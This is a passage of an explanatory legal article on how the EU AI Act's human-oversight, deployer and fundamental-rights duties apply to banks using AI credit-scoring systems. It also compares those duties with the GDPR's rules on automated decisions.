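The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments, lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The Act does not prescribe particular measures, so those in the table are examples.

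| Ability | What the provider could supply | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Error rates for applicants with short credit histories, and alerts for missing data | Give somebody time to investigate the alerts |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that asks for the reviewer's own view first | Keep workloads low enough for reviewers to check files |
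| Interpret the output correctly | A definition of the default that the model predicts, and the main factors behind each score | Check that the probabilities hold for its own borrowers |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control that changes refusals as well as approvals | Let staff use it without fear of a penalty |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A stop function that leaves pending applications undecided | Decide who may use it and what happens to waiting applicants |

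The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system that recommends credit limits to experienced underwriters may need different measures from one that refuses applicants by itself.

The ability to override is hard to apply to fully automatic lending. If the system emails a refusal within a minute, nobody can disregard the output before it reaches the applicant. But Article 14 also mentions reversing an output, so it may be enough that a supervisor can reopen the case the next day. Being able to change the model only for future applicants would probably not be enough, because Article 14 refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation".

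Stopping the system must bring it to "a safe state". In a factory, this might mean a machine stops moving. In lending, the safest course is usually to hold applications until an underwriter or an older model can decide them, because approving everyone would be reckless and refusing everyone would harm applicants who would have been approved. The example lender receives about 1,700 applications a day, so its staff may hesitate to stop the system if they have no such fallback.

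### The bank's duties as deployer

Under Article 26, the bank must use the system according to the provider's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it can decide how to organise their work. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists these duties for deployers:

- make sure that any input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative
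- monitor the system and inform the provider of problems where relevant
- suspend the system and alert the authorities if using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system, even if it only assists a human decision.

Deployers also have to report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a fault in a lending system can qualify even if the bank loses no money. If the earlier software fault with double-barrelled surnames mainly affected people with Spanish or Portuguese names, it could amount to indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin, and the bank might have to report it.

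A bank can take on the provider's duties without building a system. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's checklist, notes that Article 25 treats some deployers as providers, for example those that put their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modify it. A bank that retrains a purchased model on data about its own borrowers should check whether the change is large enough to count as a substantial modification. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then tell the bank about the system's known limitations and how it fails.

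The Act is harder to apply to scores bought from a credit reference agency. The agency runs the scoring system and sends the bank only a number, so the agency is both provider and deployer of that system, and the bank may be neither. If the bank puts the score into its own AI system, it is the deployer of that second system. If an underwriter simply reads the score, the bank can argue that it has no oversight duties under the Act, even though it decides whether to grant the loan.

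#### What banking rules already cover

In November 2025 the EBA compared the Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring, and found no significant contradictions. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the EBA considers the Act's duties on monitoring, logs and incident reports complementary to what banks already do under rules on risk management, record-keeping and IT failures.

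Under Article 26, a bank that complies with its internal governance rules under EU financial services law is treated as having met the Act's monitoring duty, and it can keep the AI system's logs with its other regulatory records. Neither provision applies to a lender that is not subject to such governance rules.

The Act makes no similar concession for human oversight. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the EBA also found no such concession for data governance or cybersecurity, even where financial law already has extensive requirements. A bank that back-tests its credit model every quarter and has an independent risk department can rely on this work for monitoring, but it must still show that the people who oversee the system understand it, can override it and have been trained to do so.

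National financial supervisors will enforce the Act against banks that use AI in their financial services, while data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the EBA plans to promote a common approach in 2026 and 2027 among financial supervisors and the authorities responsible for the AI Act.

### Fundamental rights and explanations

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of a high-risk system. Most private companies are exempt, but private lenders that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness are not. The lender has to describe:

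- how it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how it will implement human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The lender must send the results to the authority that enforces the Act and update the assessment when the facts change. For instance, a lender might refer recent immigrants to an underwriter because its automated system could misjudge them. If the underwriters later developed a six-week backlog, the assessment's description of oversight would be out of date.

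Much of this overlaps with the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Since the 2026 amendments, the lender can refer to the relevant parts of that document or copy them in, and the Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire to simplify the work.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the main elements of the decision and the role the system played in it. If a lender's underwriter agreed with a recommendation after six seconds, the lender would have to acknowledge that the decision relied heavily on the system.

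The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR covers refusals based solely on automated processing, and the new Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans. Article 86 is therefore most useful when an underwriter relies partly on an AI score to refuse someone a mortgage, or to refuse a self-employed person a business loan.

### The new dates and older systems

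The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for Annex III systems because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The new date, 2 December 2027, covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86 or of point 5(b). It simplified the impact assessment and changed the general duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Lenders must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. From December 2027, Article 26 will set a higher standard for the people assigned to oversight, who must have the necessary competence.

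The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14, 26 and 27. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it still applies from 2 August 2026. It is doubtful whether applicants can use it yet, because a lender can argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. An applicant can reply that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

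Many existing systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a lender puts a system into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly after that date. The regulation's preamble extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model. A software company that sold a scoring system to one bank in 2027 could sell the unchanged system to ten more banks in 2028 under the same exemption.

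The preamble does not explain how much change is significant. Moving a cut-off from 668 to 723 probably does not change the model's design, while replacing a scorecard with a neural network clearly does. Re-estimating the weights every year is somewhere in between. This uncertainty gives lenders a reason to keep old models unchanged, although the models' predicted probabilities become less accurate as borrowers and economic conditions change.

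#### No standard for effective oversight

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. No harmonised standard for human oversight seems to be available yet. The Commission must also publish guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and the 2026 amendments extended the guidelines to the deployer's duties in Article 26.

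Standards for human oversight will be difficult to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when the people responsible understand a system's limits well enough. A standard could easily require a training certificate and a stop button, but it would be harder to specify how many of 30 planted errors a competent underwriter should find.

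### Can the law correct automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that naming only the provider is not enough, because the deployer controls some causes of the bias.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to remain aware of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank controls workload, training and the consequences of a mistake, all of which affect how much people rely on a system. For example, a bank could give its underwriters 60 files to finish in half an hour, even if the software displays a warning on every file. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the bank's duty to appoint competent and supported staff should include making them aware of it.

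Awareness of automation bias is also a weak goal. Providers may treat it as a duty to notify users, and people who know about a bias can still have it. Smaller workloads might reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because it demands effective oversight.

Even on that reading, an authority would have to prove that something went wrong. If an underwriter confirms a refusal that the system based on another person's court judgment, she may have trusted the system too much, been tired, or misread a date. A single decision rarely reveals the cause, and an experiment that recreated her working conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions, the records and the time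 spent on each decision.

Proving bias also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. In Laux and Ruschemeier's recruitment example, the provider of a selection system promises that no group's success rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the threshold, but the employer may still judge the process fair. The provider's measure is not decisive, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds.

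A lender can reduce these difficulties because it makes thousands of similar decisions and can look for patterns across them instead of arguing about one file. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, a gap between approval rates of 30 and 40 per cent could not be due to chance, though it might have a legitimate explanation such as income. If underwriters miss 27 of 30 planted errors, the review is failing, whether the cause is automation bias or lack of time. However, the lender usually still doesn't know whether an ordinary refusal was correct.

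Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. The requirements could then change as the evidence improves, but they would be less predictable for a bank, which would have to follow research that is still developing and sometimes inconsistent.

Because Article 14 names only automation bias, a provider might also overcorrect by designing its system to encourage reviewers to disagree with the model. The extra mistakes would cost the bank money, and reviewers could reject applicants whom the model had correctly approved. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers and recruiters already underused accurate advice, so a standard for lending should test whether reviewers rely on the model too little as well as too much.

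### Can oversight make lending fairer?

Under the Act, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. This assumes that a person can notice unfairness that the provider's tests missed. The recruitment example partly supports this, because someone who knows the context can look beyond the 80 per cent threshold. Similarly, a lender's model might pass every test for equal treatment of men and women and still misread the accounts of a woman returning from maternity leave, whereas an underwriter could ask her when she went back to work.

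In Lu and Zhang's field experiment, a fuller file and an explanation together narrowed the gaps between men and women, which is some evidence that human oversight can reduce discrimination. But participants in the Joint Research Centre's study favoured people of their own nationality even when the AI did not use nationality, so a person who oversees individual decisions can also add discrimination.

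A supervisor who compares results across groups can more easily detect bias in both the model and the staff. Until recently, data protection law made this difficult, because a lender may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin and health, only in limited circumstances. The new Article 4a allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. The lender must first establish that other data, including anonymised or artificial data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. The article does not require anyone to carry out such checks.

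### Oversight and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 14 does not require a person to decide each credit application. The legislators did consider requiring human review of individual cases, since the article's final paragraph requires it for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Deployers of those systems generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act contains no equivalent rule for credit scoring, so one trained supervisor may oversee thousands of automatic refusals.

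Each of those refusals is still solely automated under the GDPR. The Act leaves the GDPR's rules on personal data in place, so even if the lender complies with Article 14 of the Act, it still needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR to automate these decisions.

The EU's data protection authorities suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could help ensure compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR. This is true when the person overseeing the system also assesses the individual application. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not rule out an automated decision. They rely on the SCHUFA judgment, which held that a score could itself be the decision even though a bank made the final choice. The argument is simpler when a lender refuses applications automatically, because the person overseeing the system never sees the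 file.

The table compares five arrangements, assuming that the AI Act's duties already apply.

| Arrangement | Human oversight under the AI Act | Solely automated under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| AI system refuses applicants, and a trained supervisor monitors it and can reverse or stop it | Can comply | Yes |
| Underwriter carefully decides each case but knows nothing about the AI system's limits | Probably inadequate | Probably not |
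| Underwriter confirms every AI recommendation without reading the file | Inadequate | Yes |
| Trained underwriter carefully decides each case, and a supervisor monitors the AI system | Can comply | No |
| Policy rule written by a manager refuses applicants automatically | The Act does not apply | Yes |

An underwriter who reads the whole file and speaks to the applicant may take a meaningful part in the decision, but the bank can still breach the AI Act if nobody is trained to notice when the system starts to fail.

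The two laws can also make different companies responsible. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the bank is normally the controller under the GDPR. They also conclude that a software company with no influence over how the bank processes applicants' data does not share that role unless the two have a specific arrangement. An applicant who wants a person to reconsider a refusal must therefore ask the bank, even if the refusal resulted from a design fault that only the software company can fix.
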